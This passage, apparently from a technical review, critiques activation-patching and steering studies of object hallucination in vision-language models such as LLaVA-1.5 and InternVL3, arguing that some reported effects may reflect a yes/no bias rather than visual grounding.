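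The design almost guarantees this result. If the right answer to the failed question is "yes", the model answered "no". The right answer to the donor question is then "no", and the model got it right, so it answered "no" there too. Since both runs end in "no", copying a state from one to the other shouldn't push the model toward "yes". Zhang excluded donors with the same right answer because they might simply transplant it, but with only two possible answers, the remaining donors can only transplant the wrong one.

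The one exception was a head in layer 20 of InternVL3, where patching corrected 26 percent of answers in one sample and 32 percent in another. Patching in random noise of the same size corrected 14 percent, and patching in zeros corrected 10 percent. The donor state leads to the wrong answer, so these corrections may come from disturbing the head.

The signal in the middle layers is also doubtful. When the model wrongly answered "no", the middle layers favoured "yes" 95 to 100 percent of the time. When it wrongly answered "yes", they favoured "no" less than 5 percent of the time. A general lean towards "yes" in those layers would produce this pattern whatever the picture shows. Zhang's repair for LLaVA-1.5, which adds the scores from a middle layer to the final ones, fits this explanation. It corrected 86 percent of the wrong "no" answers and none of the wrong "yes" answers, as a constant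 push towards "yes" would, and Zhang claims no gain in overall accuracy. The linear probes of Bendre and colleagues are better evidence that LLaVA-1.5 encodes whether an object is present.

The dual-pathway study by Liu and colleagues took a different approach to patching. They added strong noise to the image tokens at the input, which reduced accuracy to chance, then restored one attention or feed-forward block at a time to its output from the clean run. With D now standing for the score of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, the effect of a component is

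IE = D(restored) − D(noisy)

They compared these effects between questions the model answered correctly and questions on which it hallucinated. Components with a larger effect on correct answers form what they call the visual grounding pathway, which is mostly in the middle and late layers. Those with a larger effect on hallucinations form the hallucination pathway, which is mostly in early layers and at both ends of the network.

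In all five models, restoring the grounding components moved the output, on average, towards the right answer on questions the model had answered correctly, but towards the wrong answer on questions where it had hallucinated. Liu and colleagues infer that the language prior has redirected what these components encode. A simpler explanation is that the clean run itself gives the wrong answer on a hallucinated question, so restoring any part of that run tends to bring the wrong answer back. If a model has mistaken a motorcycle for a bicycle, restoring a component that accurately passes on the motorcycle's features will move the output towards the wrong answer. The result also suggests that these hallucinations depend partly on the image, since information from the clean image makes them more likely.

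Liu and colleagues also scaled the outputs of the hallucination components down to a quarter or a half of their normal size. Hallucination on held-out questions fell by 40 to 76 percent, and accuracy fell by no more than 2 points in any model. Scaling down random components did not reduce hallucination, and scaling the grounding components to zero reduced accuracy to chance. The hallucination components clearly matter, but the edit may again act through the threshold, because wherever accuracy stayed level or fell, the edit must have made at least as many right answers wrong as it corrected.

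Its effects on AMBER are some evidence that it does more than push the models towards answering "no". With the same settings, hallucination about relations between objects fell by 36 to 47 percent in three of the five models, but hallucination about attributes fell noticeably in only two. A uniform push towards "no" should have reduced wrong "yes" answers of both kinds, unless the models were much more confident about attributes.

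### How much the evidence counts

These studies suggest that the backbone already holds the visual evidence and that steering changes how much this evidence affects the answer. On this view, the answer still depends on the image, even though the edit acts in the language model and may be derived from text alone.

The simple model turns this into a prediction. If steering raises the weight from w to w + Δw, the margin changes by

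δ = Δw · v

The change is positive for the blue banana and negative for the yellow one, much like vector B's effect in the kitchen example, so the swapped-image control can test for it.

The position has good support in cases where the image conflicts with what the model expects. The "this" minus "most" vector usually produced the colour shown in the picture, and removing the copying heads usually produced the true count. Neither edit could have contained those answers. The edit that forced Qwen3-VL's attention onto one comic panel is a similar case, because it also changed which evidence the model used.

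The support is much weaker for object hallucination, where the evidence itself may be wrong. Take the question "Is there a fork?" and write the margin as w · v + p, where p is now the prior's pull towards "yes". With invented numbers, two kitchens without a fork might both give a margin of 0.4 at w = 1:

| Kitchen without a fork | v | p | Margin at w = 1 | Margin at w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
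| Empty counter, clearly seen | −2.0 | 2.4 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Spatula that looks like a fork | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Giving the image more weight corrects an answer that came from ignoring the image, but worsens one that came from misreading it. The model says "yes" in both cases, so the unsteered answer doesn't show which error it made, though masking the spatula would. Studies of blue bananas and false counts select cases where the model ignores the image, since they use clear pictures and often only those the model has already read correctly. How far their results apply to hallucination depends on what share of hallucinations come from ignoring the image rather than misreading it.
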